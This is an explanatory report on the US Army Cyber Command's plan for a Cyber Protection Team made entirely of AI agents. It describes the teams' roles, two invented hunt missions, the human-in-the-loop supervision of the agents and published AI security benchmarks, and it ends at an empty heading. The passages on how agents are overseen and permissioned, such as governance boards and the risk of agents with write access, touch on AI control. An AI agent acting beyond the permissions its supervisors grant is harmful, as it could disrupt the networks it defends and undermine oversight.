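# The US Army's Plan for a Cyber Protection Team Made Entirely of AI Agents

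## What a Cyber Protection Team is and who serves on it

A Cyber Protection Team is a defensive unit of the US military that finds and removes intruders on computer networks and helps the networks' owners keep them out. The Army's teams belong to US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), the headquarters that operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks. On 12 October 2026, the head of ARCYBER, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army that a task force in the command had "mapped out" an entire team of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the source for Eubank's remarks, quotes only the words "mapped out" and paraphrases the rest.

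What the agents would have to do depends on what the people do now.

### Where the teams sit

The US military's networks together form the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. (Some 2026 documents use the department's newer name, Department of War.) US Cyber Command directs both the defence of these networks and the country's offensive operations in cyberspace. Each armed service supports Cyber Command through its own headquarters, and the Army's is ARCYBER.

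Cyber Command's tactical units make up the Cyber Mission Force, which has four kinds of team, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). National Mission Teams watch foreign adversaries and block their attacks on the country. Combat Mission Teams run cyber operations for the military's combatant commands, such as US European Command. Support Teams supply the National and Combat teams with analysis and plans. Cyber Protection Teams defend the DODIN. The force reached full operating capacity in May 2018 with more than 6,200 people. In April 2022 it had 133 teams in total, with 14 more due over the next few years, according to *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

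Army protection teams sit in battalions under the Cyber Protection Brigade. The brigade had 20 teams in October 2017, according to Defense Daily's *Army Cyber Protection Teams Building Defense Operations With Mobile Kits*, though that number may well have changed. In a more recent job advertisement, U.S. Army Cyber Command put the brigade's strength at over 1,300 soldiers and civilians. Twenty teams of 39 people, the size the Army gave in 2017, would total only 780, so either the number of teams has grown or a good part of the brigade works outside them. Some of the brigade certainly does other work, since at the end of 2024 it took over the mission of a "red team" battalion, which played the attacker, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Information Operations Command battalion inactivates* (2024). The Army Reserve has a separate Cyber Protection Brigade that is still growing. It activated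 a new battalion in California in April 2026, according to Thomas (2026) in *New cyber battalion bolsters Army Reserve's digital defense*.

### The four functions

Cyber Command sets out the teams' purpose in Cyber Warfare Publication (CWP) 3-33.4, *Cyber Protection Team Organization, Functions, and Employment*, which has editions dated January 2020 and May 2022. *Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations* (Wleklinski, Logan and colleagues, 2025) takes four functions from the 2020 edition: hunt, clear, enable hardening and assess. Hunting means searching for intruders who have got past a network's ordinary defences. Clearing means removing them and any programs or accounts they left behind. Enabling hardening means helping the network's owner close the weaknesses that let the intruders in, and assessing means judging how secure the network is.

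Team members work across all four functions rather than in a separate department for each. Air Combat Command (2024), which sets training standards for the Air Force's teams, tracks every crew member's proficiency in all four. ARCYBER's advertisement for a network analyst also lists all four as duties of the job. An agent that replaced one analyst would therefore need to take part in all four functions.

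A base or command already has administrators who keep its network running, and one of the department's 23 cybersecurity service providers, which manage and protect networks for other organisations, may watch over it too. GAO calls this everyday work "threat agnostic" because it aims to fix known weaknesses regardless of who might exploit them. A Cyber Protection Team, by contrast, comes in because of a particular threat. Lt. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who led ARCYBER in 2017, described the target to reporters that October as "someone that does not want to be found in our network".

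The team also visits the network only for a short time. It brings its own servers, software and sensors, which have internal defences so that an intruder still on the network cannot infect them. It relies on the local administrators to learn what normal activity on that network looks like, and it does not control the machines. A participant in Cyber Command's annual defensive exercise told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, in 2017 that no owner would hand over "the keys to the kingdom", and that a visiting team has to go through the local defender to get its recommended changes made. The leader of another team in the exercise did not want the keys anyway, because the team would eventually have to leave.

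AI agents on such a team would start with the same handicaps unless the Army gave them standing access to networks that human teams only visit.

### How the team divides its people

Maj. Josh Rykowski, then a mission team leader in the Cyber Protection Brigade, described the Army's arrangement at the same October 2017 briefing. Each team of 39 had a headquarters section that handled administration and some of the planning, two mission elements that went out to work on networks, and a support element. The elements had the same personnel and equipment so that the team could swap one for another or send them on separate missions. C4ISRNET's account of the briefing does not break the 39 down by job.

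Cyber Command soon began to question the team design. In May 2019 Brig. Gen. Paul Stanton, then its deputy director of current operations, described an effort to define the "unit of action", the smallest group with the right mix of skills to carry out a useful mission. His example for defensive work included four kinds of people: a network engineer, an analyst of individual computers, an intelligence analyst and a leader. Pomerleau (2019) reported in *Cyber Command is decoding how to best (re)organize teams* that the command had made no formal change at that point.

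A larger reform, CYBERCOM 2.0, has followed. In slides on the Senate Armed Services Committee's website, U.S. Cyber Command criticises its earlier staffing model for treating cyber specialists as generalists. To fix this, the command plans to have dedicated units of experts, such as one for space systems and another for energy infrastructure, according to its summary of the plan. Neither the 2019 discussion nor this plan gives a new headcount for a Cyber Protection Team, so 39 people is best read as the size in 2017.

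The fullest public description of the positions is an Air Force manual, Air Combat Command's *Cyber Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter (CVA/H)* (2024). It governs Air Force teams, but all the services' teams must meet Cyber Command's standards. Air Combat Command changed its titles for the leaders to match the 2022 edition of CWP 3-33.4, though the manual's reference list still cites the 2020 edition. The table adds the headquarters staff that Rykowski mentioned and two jobs from Army sources, the analytic support officer and the data engineer.

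| Position | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Run the team's administration and do part of its planning |
| Team lead | Leads the support element, directs training, and deals with higher headquarters and network owners |
| Mission element lead | Plans a mission, runs it and answers for how it goes |
| Crew lead | Manages the analysts in one crew and links them to the mission element lead |
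| Network analyst | Searches the traffic between computers for signs of an intruder |
| Host analyst | Examines individual computers for weak settings and malicious programs |
| Network technician | Keeps the team's equipment ready and advises on how the network fits together |
| All-source analyst | Obtains intelligence about the adversary and reports the team's findings back |
| Analytic support officer | Uses statistics, programming and machine learning to find intrusions in very large sets of data |
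| Data engineer | Gets records from many sources into a form that the analysts can search and trust |

The analytic support officer does not always belong to a team. *Analytic Support Officers* (Szewczyk and Ehrnstein, 2025), written by two captains in the Cyber Protection Brigade, describes officers who support both Cyber Protection Teams and separate analytic support cells. There is less evidence that the data engineer belongs on a team. The job is not among the Air Force's positions, and Lawrence mentions it only as one of the first for which ARCYBER's task force developed agents.

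Air Combat Command treats the mission element lead and the crew lead as positions that a host analyst or a network analyst fills for a mission. When a mission has only one crew, the same person fills both. Neither position is a "work role" in the Pentagon's terms, which matters because ARCYBER assigns its agents to work roles.

### Work roles and AI agents

A work role is an entry in the Defense Department's catalogue of cyber jobs, the *Cyber Workforce Framework*. The department's chief information officer maintains the framework, which has 74 work roles in seven groups. Each entry consists of a definition, a representative list of tasks, and the knowledge, skills and abilities those tasks require. The catalogue covers many jobs outside Cyber Protection Teams, including lawyers, software testers and database managers, but a few entries were plainly written with these teams in mind. For example,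 the DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public cyber website, defines a network technician as someone who brings knowledge of network infrastructure to the Cyber Protection Team, helps define the scope of a mission and identifies the "terrain", meaning the computers and connections on which the team will work.

To qualify for a role, people must show that they can perform the tasks listed in Cyber Command's job qualification record, which has levels running from basic through senior to master. In the Air Force, Air Combat Command requires new crew members to have a certified record at the basic level to count as qualified, and at the senior level to count as ready for their squadron's missions. They must also repeat certain tasks to stay mission-ready. A new network analyst, for example, must configure a firewall on a Linux or Unix machine at least every 90 days, and an experienced one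 at least every 180. Analysts who miss the deadline lose mission-ready status until they do the task again.

A work role is a convenient starting point for building an agent because it supplies a job description and a set of tasks for testing the agent. It is a less complete guide to building a team. A host analyst's task list covers one person's work, but the team's leads do much of the coordination, such as deciding which clue to follow or when to stop.

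The agents differ from both chatbots and ordinary security software. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent can take actions itself. Someone gives the model a goal, such as finding every computer on a network that has contacted a suspicious address. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the traffic records. The software around the model runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. The cycle repeats until the model reports an answer or reaches a limit that its operators have set. The surrounding software also determines which tools the model can use and which actions must wait for a person's approval.

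Conventional security software also searches records automatically, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, which lets it pursue clues nobody foresaw but can also lead to unexpected mistakes. Several agents can divide a job much as a human crew does, with one agent building on what another has found.

### One mission from tasking to report

Suppose that a computer at an Army supply depot begins sending small amounts of data abroad every night. The order of events in this invented example follows the six-step process in the 2020 edition of CWP 3-33.4, which Wleklinski and colleagues break down into 126 tasks. The crew's procedures follow Air Combat Command's manual. Army teams also have their own handbook, *Hunt Operations*. Soldier Systems, a military equipment site, describes the handbook's methods as a guide and "not prescriptive",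 so a real Army mission might differ in detail.

The strange traffic triggers the mission, though new threat intelligence or a commander's campaign plan could also have done so. Planners at the headquarters above the team agree with the depot's commander that the mission should establish whether someone has broken in and, if so, get them out. The planners then survey the site, map the network and study the likely adversary. They conclude that the inventory database matters most, because the depot cannot ship anything without it. They decide on one mission element with two crews, and the headquarters issues the orders.

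The team now does most of the work. The mission element lead writes a plan covering the rules the crews must follow on the depot's network, the conditions for calling the mission off, and what to do if something breaks. The all-source analyst briefs everyone on a foreign hacking group that has attacked other depots. The network technician prepares the kit. The element then rehearses the plan around a table, and the lead checks that each member's training is up to date. Anyone who fails this "go/no-go" check may use the equipment only under an instructor's supervision.

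The crews may work on the depot's network only during the "vulnerability window", a period that higher headquarters has authorised. They connect their sensors and confirm that they work. The depot's administrators explain which nightly transfers are routine backups. After ruling those out, a network analyst finds one server that contacts the same foreign address at 2:10 each morning. The crew lead assigns the server to a host analyst, who copies its memory and finds a hidden program running under an administrator's stolen password.

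To find out whether other machines show the same pattern of behaviour, the data engineer gathers records from several hundred of the depot's computers into one searchable store. The analytic support officer writes a statistical test for the pattern, runs it on the whole collection and finds two more machines. The crew leads pass all the findings to the mission element lead, who sends a situation report to the depot and to headquarters.

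So far the team has been hunting. It needs the depot's agreement to clear the network. The administrators block the foreign address and cancel the stolen password, and with their permission the host analyst removes the hidden program from the three machines. The network analyst watches the following night and sees no contact. To harden the network, the team recommends that the depot require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in remotely. The administrators test that change on a few machines and then make it themselves, because they will have to work with it after the team leaves.

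Each crew lead then debriefs their crew, and the mission element lead debriefs the whole element. They reconstruct what happened and look for the causes of anything that went wrong. If the crews lost half a day because nobody had asked for the backup schedule beforehand, for example, that goes into the lessons for the next mission. The all-source analyst sends what the team learned about the hackers to the intelligence agencies. The team writes a report that summarizes the mission and records whether the team achieved its task, and it keeps its logs and supporting evidence for a year. The planners at headquarters compare the results with their original objectives and recommend how to use the next team better.

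## What Eubank said in October 2026 and how far the work had gone

The claim that ARCYBER has planned a whole team of agents rests on one sentence in one news report. Eubank spoke in the "Warriors Corner" series of talks at the Association of the United States Army's conference in Washington. Lawrence reported the talk the same day for DefenseScoop, a defence technology outlet. Ceder (2026) gave a second account a week later in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. It covers how people supervise the agents but does not mention a Cyber Protection Team.

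### Quotation and paraphrase

According to Lawrence, ARCYBER's task force started with a handful of work roles for agents, such as exploitation analysts and data engineers. It has since "mapped out" an entire team, including analytic support and network analysts. Only the words "mapped out" are quoted, and Lawrence's summary may well be fair, but it doesn't specify what "entire" means. It could mean an agent for each of the team's posts (there were 39 in 2017), or one kind of agent for each work role, which ARCYBER could copy as often as it liked. Or the task force might have drawn a chart of the human team and marked the jobs that agents could do.

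Mapping something out means planning it, but Lawrence next quotes Eubank as saying, "The task force has built those out." Eubank continued, "They've been training them, and then having them do operations inside of a sandbox." A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where people can try out agents without touching a live network.

It is unclear what Eubank meant by "those". Lawrence puts the quotation straight after the list of roles, so Eubank seems to mean that an agent exists for every role on the team. But he might have meant only the roles he had just named, or the handful that the task force started with. If so, ARCYBER had a plan for the whole team but agents for only part of it.

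What the agents were doing on real networks is even less clear. Lawrence's story opens by reporting that ARCYBER is allowing agents to work in the Army's portion of the DODIN. Further down, Lawrence paraphrases Eubank as saying that humans oversee the agents, retrain them and have let them work inside the Army's network "over time". Only the words "over time" are in quotation marks, and they could describe either agents that already work on the network after a gradual introduction or a process that has barely begun.

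Eubank was clearer about supervision. Ceder quotes him as telling the conference, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." "Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve or check an agent's work before it takes effect or continues.

### Task Force Lexington

ARCYBER was experimenting with agents before Eubank took command. In August 2025 his predecessor, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, described about a dozen AI projects at varying stages of maturity (FedTech, 2025, *TechNet Augusta*). Some involved agents, while others involved AI assistants or teams of people and machines. Barrett called the data that ARCYBER collects from the Army's network "ammunition" for these projects. Eubank took over on 3 December 2025 (Roman, 2025, *Chief of Staff of the Army promotes new commander as Barrett retires*). The following March, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll visited the command at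 Fort Gordon, Georgia, and saw some of its AI work (Wills, 2026, *Secretary of the Army sees future of cyber warfare, AI integration*).

In April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences and arguably came faster than people could respond. Eubank told reporters afterwards that AI capabilities he had expected in 12 to 18 months had "arrived today", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that he also asked where in cyber defence AI should have autonomy.

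ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington the same month. Eubank attributed the decision to a West Coast trip rather than to the exercise. Members of the command had gone there to meet what he called "a bunch of really smart folks", and they returned convinced that the best way to bring AI into the command was to form a small group and give it no other job. In an earlier speech, Eubank had mentioned a trip to the Pentagon's innovation hub in California. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, also by Lawrence, reported his explanation after he made the task force public on 19 August 2026 at TechNet Augusta, an Army technology conference in Georgia.

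In August Eubank told DefenseScoop that the group had about eight to ten civilians and service members under a lieutenant colonel who was about to be promoted. On a panel at the conference he said "a soon-to-be O-6", the pay grade of a colonel, led "about 10" people, according to *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) from AFCEA, the association that organises the conference. In October Lawrence wrote that "nearly a dozen" people staffed the task force at its outset and that a colonel headed it. The ranks are consistent if the promotion came through between the two reports and Lawrence used the new title for the early period too. Neither October report gives the group's current size.

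The planned all-agent team is one of several projects for those ten or so people, a group about a quarter the size of a single human Cyber Protection Team. Eubank told the August panel that they develop and train the agents and build the "harnesses", the software around each model. They also take requests for help with AI from anyone in the command, including for everyday jobs such as writing situation reports.

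Even so, Eubank said in August that the task force was "way ahead" of where he had thought it would be. DefenseScoop paraphrased him as saying that in about 45 days it had created and trained agents that mimicked human workflows. If the 45 days began when the task force did, the first agents were working by some time between mid-May and mid-June. This is a modest claim, because an agent can take the same steps as an analyst, such as opening the traffic records, filtering them and writing up anything odd, and still miss the intruder. Eubank did not name the workflows or explain how anyone had judged the result.

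By October the task force was also sharing tools it had built. Lawrence names one recipient, the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), which is responsible for defending the whole DODIN. Lawrence refers to tools rather than agents, and these could be anything from a harness to a program that sorts records, so the report is weak evidence that anyone outside ARCYBER is running the agents.

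### The 17 agentic mission elements

ARCYBER calls a working group of AI agents an "agentic mission element", after the mission elements of its human teams, but it has not published what such a group contains.

DefenseScoop and AFCEA both covered the August panel, but their reports differ on what the number 17 counts. DefenseScoop writes that the command employs "17 agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" that search the DODIN every day, so 17 could be the total for both kinds. AFCEA writes that ARCYBER has an agentic red team, meaning agents that play the attacker, and "17 agentic mission elements, along with cyber protection team mission elements". In this version, all 17 are agentic and the cyber protection team elements are counted separately. Neither outlet quotes Eubank directly on the number.

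AFCEA's version is easier to believe. If the brigade still had the 20 teams it had in 2017, with two mission elements each, it would have 40 human elements, too many to fit in a combined total of 17. DefenseScoop's wording might still be right if the "cyber protection mission elements" were themselves made of agents, or if Eubank counted only some of the human ones.

If all 17 elements are agentic, they would be enough for eight teams, with one left over. Yet two months later Eubank presented the mapping of a single all-agent team as progress. The most likely explanation is that an agentic mission element is much narrower than a human one. It might be, for example, a few agents that together search one kind of record, with no counterpart to the technician who prepares the kit or the lead who writes the plan. This is a guess from the numbers, but a task force of ten people is more likely to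 have built 17 narrow elements by August than the equivalent of 17 full crews.

The small staff also limits who can watch the agents. Ceder reports that every AI team checked in with a human team daily. If there were 17 elements, ten people would be too few to supervise one each, so either some people oversee several or ARCYBER draws supervisors from outside the task force.

### From a list of roles to a working team

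There are several stages between planning a team of agents and sending it on a mission, and ARCYBER could be far along on some and not have started others. The table gives the best evidence for each stage as of mid-October 2026.

| Stage | Best evidence | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Roles listed | Eubank's "mapped out", with the roles in Lawrence's paraphrase | Yes |
| Agents built | Eubank, quoted by Lawrence: the task force "has built those out" | Yes, for at least some roles |
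| Agents trained | Eubank, quoted by AFCEA in August and Lawrence in October | Under way, to an unknown standard |
| Operations in a sandbox | Eubank, quoted by Lawrence | Yes |
| Supervised work on the Army's network | Paraphrases by DefenseScoop and Lawrence | Probably, for some agents |
| Unsupervised work | Eubank, quoted by Ceder, put a human in the loop for all work | No |
| A complete agent team on a mission | None | No sign of it |

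Eubank's descriptions of the agents' training are his most confident and the hardest to check. He said in August that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, as a human does. In October he said that ARCYBER treats each agent like a human operator, "so they are basic". He may have meant the lowest level on the human record, which is also called basic. Ceder paraphrases the same talk as describing agents trained to be masters of their craft, and master is the highest level. Probably neither word was meant as a formal grade, but ARCYBER has not published a completed record for any agent that would settle the question.

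The evidence about live networks is unclear, because Eubank seems to have described the agents as further along in August than in October. DefenseScoop reported in August that mission elements were searching the DODIN every day, but in October Eubank was quoted as saying the agents were in a sandbox.

The August and October accounts could be reconciled in at least three ways. First, the agents may have been at different stages. In August Eubank listed developers, data engineers, host analysts and exploitation analysts as roles for agents, and the October report adds analytic support and network analysts. The earlier agents could have moved on to the network while the newer ones were still practising. Second, the agents may search copies of the network's records inside the sandbox. ARCYBER was already collecting data from the Army's network for its AI projects in 2025, and an agent reading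 copied traffic logs would in a sense be searching the DODIN without having access to the live network. Third, the human mission elements, which appear in the same sentence, may have done most of the daily searching in August.

The first explanation fits the most evidence. Lawrence's October story reports both sandbox operations and work in the Army's portion of the DODIN, and describes people checking an agent's work "in the network" before the pair moves on to the next task. AFCEA quotes Eubank's August description of the usual sequence, in which the agents are trained and then "get set on a mission with a human watching". He did not say where those missions took place. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* says outright that agents are already hunting on networks, but it draws on Breaking Defense's coverage of the same August remarks, so it is not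 independent evidence.

The reports also don't specify which permissions the agents had, so supervised work on a live network could carry very different risks. An agent that can only read records can waste an analyst's time with a false alarm, while one that can change settings could cut a depot off from its own database.

Ceder writes that a governance board in ARCYBER decides whether an agent may do a task without human intervention. Eubank said in October that all work had a human in the loop, so by his account no agent was working unsupervised at that point. His August wording was a little looser. He said then that humans were "in and on the loop", and a person who is only on the loop watches the agent and can step in but need not approve each action.

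Nobody has reported a full team of agents carrying out a mission like the one at the invented supply depot, from the first plan to the final report, or completing an exercise in a sandbox. Eubank's sandbox quotation refers to agents doing "operations", which could describe a dozen agents practising separate jobs. That would not show that they can work as a team, because a network analyst's discovery is useful only if the host analyst is given the right server to examine and someone decides when to stop looking.

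### Why ARCYBER wants agents

Eubank says he wants agents because he needs more workers. "We have to augment our workforce", he told DefenseScoop in August, and he called creating and training agents the fastest, easiest and smartest way to do it. In a press release about the same conference, the Army argued that it cannot rely on people alone to find and deal with every weakness fast enough. Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026) quotes the release as describing agents that "augment cyber professionals while maintaining human oversight".

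Others at the conference also described a workforce under strain. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's chief information officer, said that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed, according to TechRadar. Col. John Hosey, who runs the Army Cyber School, said the Army was trying "to field technology at speed" while depending on its supply of people, AFCEA reported. None of these officers gave a number of vacant posts or a backlog of missions, so it is impossible to say how large the gap is or how many agents would fill it. Pay may add to the strain, because a new Pentagon incentive scheme for cyber skills is expected to bring significant pay cuts for cyber troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank*, a page that collects the outlet's stories about the general.

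In April, Eubank had sounded less satisfied with augmentation. "It's not just about augmenting the human," he told reporters after the tabletop exercise, according to Axios. "If it is, then we're going to be more behind than we believe." This need not contradict what he said in August. When a human analyst gets a better tool, the analyst's own speed still limits how fast the work gets done. But augmenting a workforce can also mean adding workers, and agents assigned their own work roles are closer to that.

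Mixed crews of people and agents would relieve a shortage of people, because each agent could take over the routine searching from an analyst. An all-agent team makes more sense if the main problem is speed, since people checking every step would slow the work down. But in October people were still checking every step. Under those rules, an all-agent team would still need human staff, and any reduction in staff would depend on how many agents one supervisor could handle.

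AFCEA reports that ARCYBER's leaders were working to make sure their people know agents will not replace humans, and that the command planned a "rigorous" training event for September on the basics of AI and what it can and cannot do. Rey likewise described AI as a way to free people from processing information by hand so they could make decisions faster.

The assurance is hard to test against the plan because it is public only in paraphrase and Eubank has not explained where an all-agent team would fit. If ARCYBER added the team to the existing ones, nobody would lose a post. If it replaced a human team, several dozen people would need other work, perhaps supervising agents. They would still be employed, but agents would be doing their old jobs.

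### What ARCYBER has not published

ARCYBER has not said how many agents it has, and the number cannot be calculated from the 17 mission elements because their size is unknown. Even a total would need explaining, because ten copies of one network analyst agent could count as one agent or ten.

The all-agent team's status is just as unclear. Neither October report mentions a name or commander for the team, or a place for it in the Cyber Protection Brigade. It may exist only as a design by the task force.

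Eubank gave no date for finishing the team or sending it on a mission. The nearest thing to a timetable is an Axios report from April, which said ARCYBER planned to try new AI tools in its internal testing lab, potentially in cycles of 30 to 90 days, before moving them into formal procurement. Those cycles might indicate how quickly the command likes to work, but they don't show when an agent team will be ready.

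Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in August that AI for cyber operations now needs dedicated funding, some of which might come from outside the Army. ARCYBER cannot pay for its AI work from its operating budget alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says* (2026). Pugh was talking about cyber capabilities across the Army, and the article gives no figure for Task Force Lexington. Eubank added at the same conference that the military was "never going to have" enough computing power. Running a full team of agents around the clock would increase demand for it.

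Test results would be the most useful evidence. Eubank gave only one performance figure, saying that an agent did in two days what takes an analytic support officer six months, but he did not describe the task or offer any check of the answers. He also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point", which is reassuring about their behaviour but does not show whether they found any intruders. A basic evaluation would hide known intrusions in a practice network and count how many the agents found, how many false alarms they raised, and how a human crew did on the same network. ARCYBER may have run such tests in its sandbox, but it has not released any results.

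A recording of the October session would settle what Eubank meant by "those". The Army has let the public watch such talks before. DVIDS, the US military's media service, posted a 31-minute briefing from the previous year's conference as *Non-Kinetic Warfare* (2025). For the 2026 session, the only visible Army material is a captioned photograph of Eubank speaking, which both news reports carry. As of 16 November, DefenseScoop's page on the general listed nothing newer than Lawrence's report of 12 October.

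## The network analyst and the host analyst

The network analyst and the host analyst do most of a Cyber Protection Team's searching. The network analyst searches the traffic between computers, and the host analyst searches individual computers, or "hosts". People outside the Army can judge this part of the planned agent team most easily, because researchers have tested AI agents on similar tasks.

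### What each analyst examines

A network analyst works mainly with flow records and packet captures. A flow record, like a line on a telephone bill, shows which two computers communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. A packet capture is a copy of the traffic itself, and the analyst can read any unencrypted part of it. The official definition of the role on DoD Cyber Exchange centres on finding anomalies in traffic and packet captures, but also includes helping to map the network, writing detection rules, and building alerts and dashboards. Air Combat Command expects its network analysts to be able to reconstruct a network from captures and flow data. Full captures take up a lot of storage, so Air Force teams may delete them within 15 days of a mission or keep compressed copies for up to 90 days.

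A host analyst looks at the programs running on a computer, the accounts that started them, the files they touched and the logs they left. The abilities DoD Cyber Exchange lists for the role include analysing several copies of computers' working memory and writing a timeline of the break-in. Analysts examine memory because some malicious programs never save a file to disk. They may also compare running programs with databases of known good and bad ones, and contribute to a plan for reducing the network owner's risks. The catalogue marks these abilities as "additional" rather than core, so ARCYBER could call an agent a host analyst without showing that it has them all.

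Each analyst can find things that the other would miss. When an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the network traffic may look ordinary, but the computer's logs may show that the account then ran odd commands. An intruder who controls a computer can delete its logs, but usually cannot delete what a separate network sensor has recorded.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated this overlap by simulating intrusions and working out which records would be enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. Host records alone were enough for 85.3% of the actions and network records alone for 37.3%, with 25.3% in both groups. A team with only host analyst agents would therefore have missed about 12% of the actions, which could be established only from network records. The split would differ on a real network, and the simulation slightly favours the host analyst because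 it counts connections logged by a computer's own sensors as host records.

### One hunt through both jobs

The Army's handbook, *Hunt Operations*, is for the Cyber Protection Brigade and the units that ask for its help, according to Soldier Systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes its own method in its *Active Defense Capability Set Technical Manual*. Its hunters first model what an intruder does, then form a hypothesis and decide what data they need. They focus on behaviour because an attacker can change internet addresses in minutes but finds it much harder to change working habits.

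Suppose intelligence reports describe a hacking group that steals administrators' passwords and then moves through a network using Windows' built-in remote-administration features. The group uses very little malicious software, so antivirus products have little to detect. A team at a fictional Army training base turns the reports into a testable hypothesis: if the group is in the base's network, some computer that does not belong to an administrator has been sending commands to other computers.

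The analysts next decide which records would confirm or refute the hypothesis. The network analyst needs flow records from inside the base, because a sensor on its internet connection would miss traffic between computers on the base. The host analyst needs each computer's log-in records and a history of the programs it has run. The base keeps both for 30 days, so finding nothing would clear the network only for that period.

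The network analyst lists every computer that opened a remote-administration connection in those 30 days and finds 46. The base's administrators recognise 41 as their own workstations or servers that install updates. Four belong to a contractor who services the classroom simulators once a month. The last is a scheduling-office desktop that connected to three file servers at 11:40 on a Sunday night.

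The host analyst now examines that desktop. Someone was using an administrator's account on it at the time, but the administrator was on leave. The previous Thursday, an email attachment had opened a command window. The host analyst copies the desktop's memory, finds a hidden program still running, and traces it to a scheduled task that restarts it whenever the computer reboots. Records on the file servers show that the same account copied a folder of personnel files to the desktop. The network analyst then checks whether the files left the base and finds that an encrypted upload of about the same size went to an address abroad early on Monday.

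The analysts' finding should separate what they know from what they suspect. They know that someone else used the administrator's account from the desktop, and they suspect that the personnel files went abroad but cannot confirm this because of the encryption. They recommend that the base reset the password and block remote administration from ordinary desktops. The network analyst also writes a rule that raises an alert if another unexpected computer attempts remote administration.

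| Step | What an agent could do with query tools | What requires knowledge of this network |
|---|---|---|
| Form the hypothesis | Read the intelligence and propose behaviour to look for | Which systems matter most to the base |
| Choose the records | List the available logs and the dates they cover | Where the sensors are and what they miss |
| Search the traffic | Find the 46 computers | Very little |
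| Rule out normal activity | Compare the 46 with a written inventory | The contractor's visits and anything else missing from the inventory |
| Examine the desktop | Read the logs, check the programs and build a timeline | Whether the administrator was at work |
| Trace the files | Match the size and time of each transfer | Whether the base does business with the foreign address |
| Recommend changes | Draft the report and the detection rule | Whether the changes would lock out the contractor |

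An agent could do nearly all the searching in this example, but the administrators' knowledge cut the list from 46 computers to one. MITRE's *TTP-Based Hunting* (2021) advises hunt teams to work with a network's owners to learn which harmless activity might look suspicious. The base could write down much of what the administrators know. With a complete inventory, a leave calendar and a list of contractors' visits, an agent could rule out the same 45 computers without asking anyone.

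An agent that stayed on a network for months could also learn directly what activity is normal there, which a visiting human team has no time to do. But if an intruder arrived before the agent, the agent might learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

### What ARCYBER has announced

DefenseScoop reported in August 2026 that the agents' work roles included host analysts, and Lawrence added network analysts in October. ARCYBER has not described a hunt that either kind of agent has carried out.

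It is also unclear which AI models the agents use. Eubank said in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones sold by the large AI companies. His reasons included the cost of running them and a lack of AI governance. Most published tests use those frontier models, so ARCYBER's agents might do considerably worse than those tests suggest. The Army might make up some of the difference by training its agents on its own procedures.

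### The tests of 2025

The first large test of agents on this kind of work came mainly from Microsoft's security researchers. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, and collected 57 tables of its logs. They gave each agent some details of a security alert and a question that took several steps through the logs to answer. For example, an agent might have to trace a user's name to an email and then to a compromised account. The agent had 25 turns to query the database and had to work out for itself how the tables were organised.

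Each correct answer to the 589 test questions scored 1. A wrong answer could earn partial credit if it included clues leading to the answer, with 0.4 for the last clue before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.293 and its later o3 model 0.456. By the final version of the paper, GPT-5.1 had reached 0.582 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score of 0.606. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

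A side experiment with GPT-4o is less dated than the scores. With both raw logs and alerts, the model averaged 0.260. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts, to imitate an attack that security software had failed to detect, the average fell to 0.213. With only the alerts, it rose to 0.459, partly because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts. Agents on a Cyber Protection Team would often have to work without alerts, the condition in which GPT-4o scored lowest.

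In *CyberSOCEval* (2025), Meta and the security company CrowdStrike tested a different skill, interpreting evidence. A model answers multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence reports and about what malicious programs did when researchers ran them in a sandbox. The second task resembles what a host analyst does after finding a suspicious program. The test doesn't measure whether the model can find evidence, because it receives the relevant report at the start.

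The main score gives credit only when a model picks every correct option and no others. A model that picks two right options and one wrong one scores zero, although a more lenient second measure gives it two thirds of the credit. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which describes this scoring, skipped the malware task because the prompts were too long. A full prompt could contain 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, but the paper's small models were trained on no more than 8,000 at a time. ARCYBER could face the same problem if it has chosen small models to save money.

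Other work from that year gives some support to ARCYBER's practice of teaching agents human workflows. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) found that models did better when led through a fixed sequence of hunting steps than when they reasoned freely. AI also looks promising for the network analyst's job of writing detection rules. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), one system turned threat reports into draft rules for cloud networks with 92% precision (the share of its output that was right) and 98% recall (the share of the right answers that it found).

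### Results from 2026

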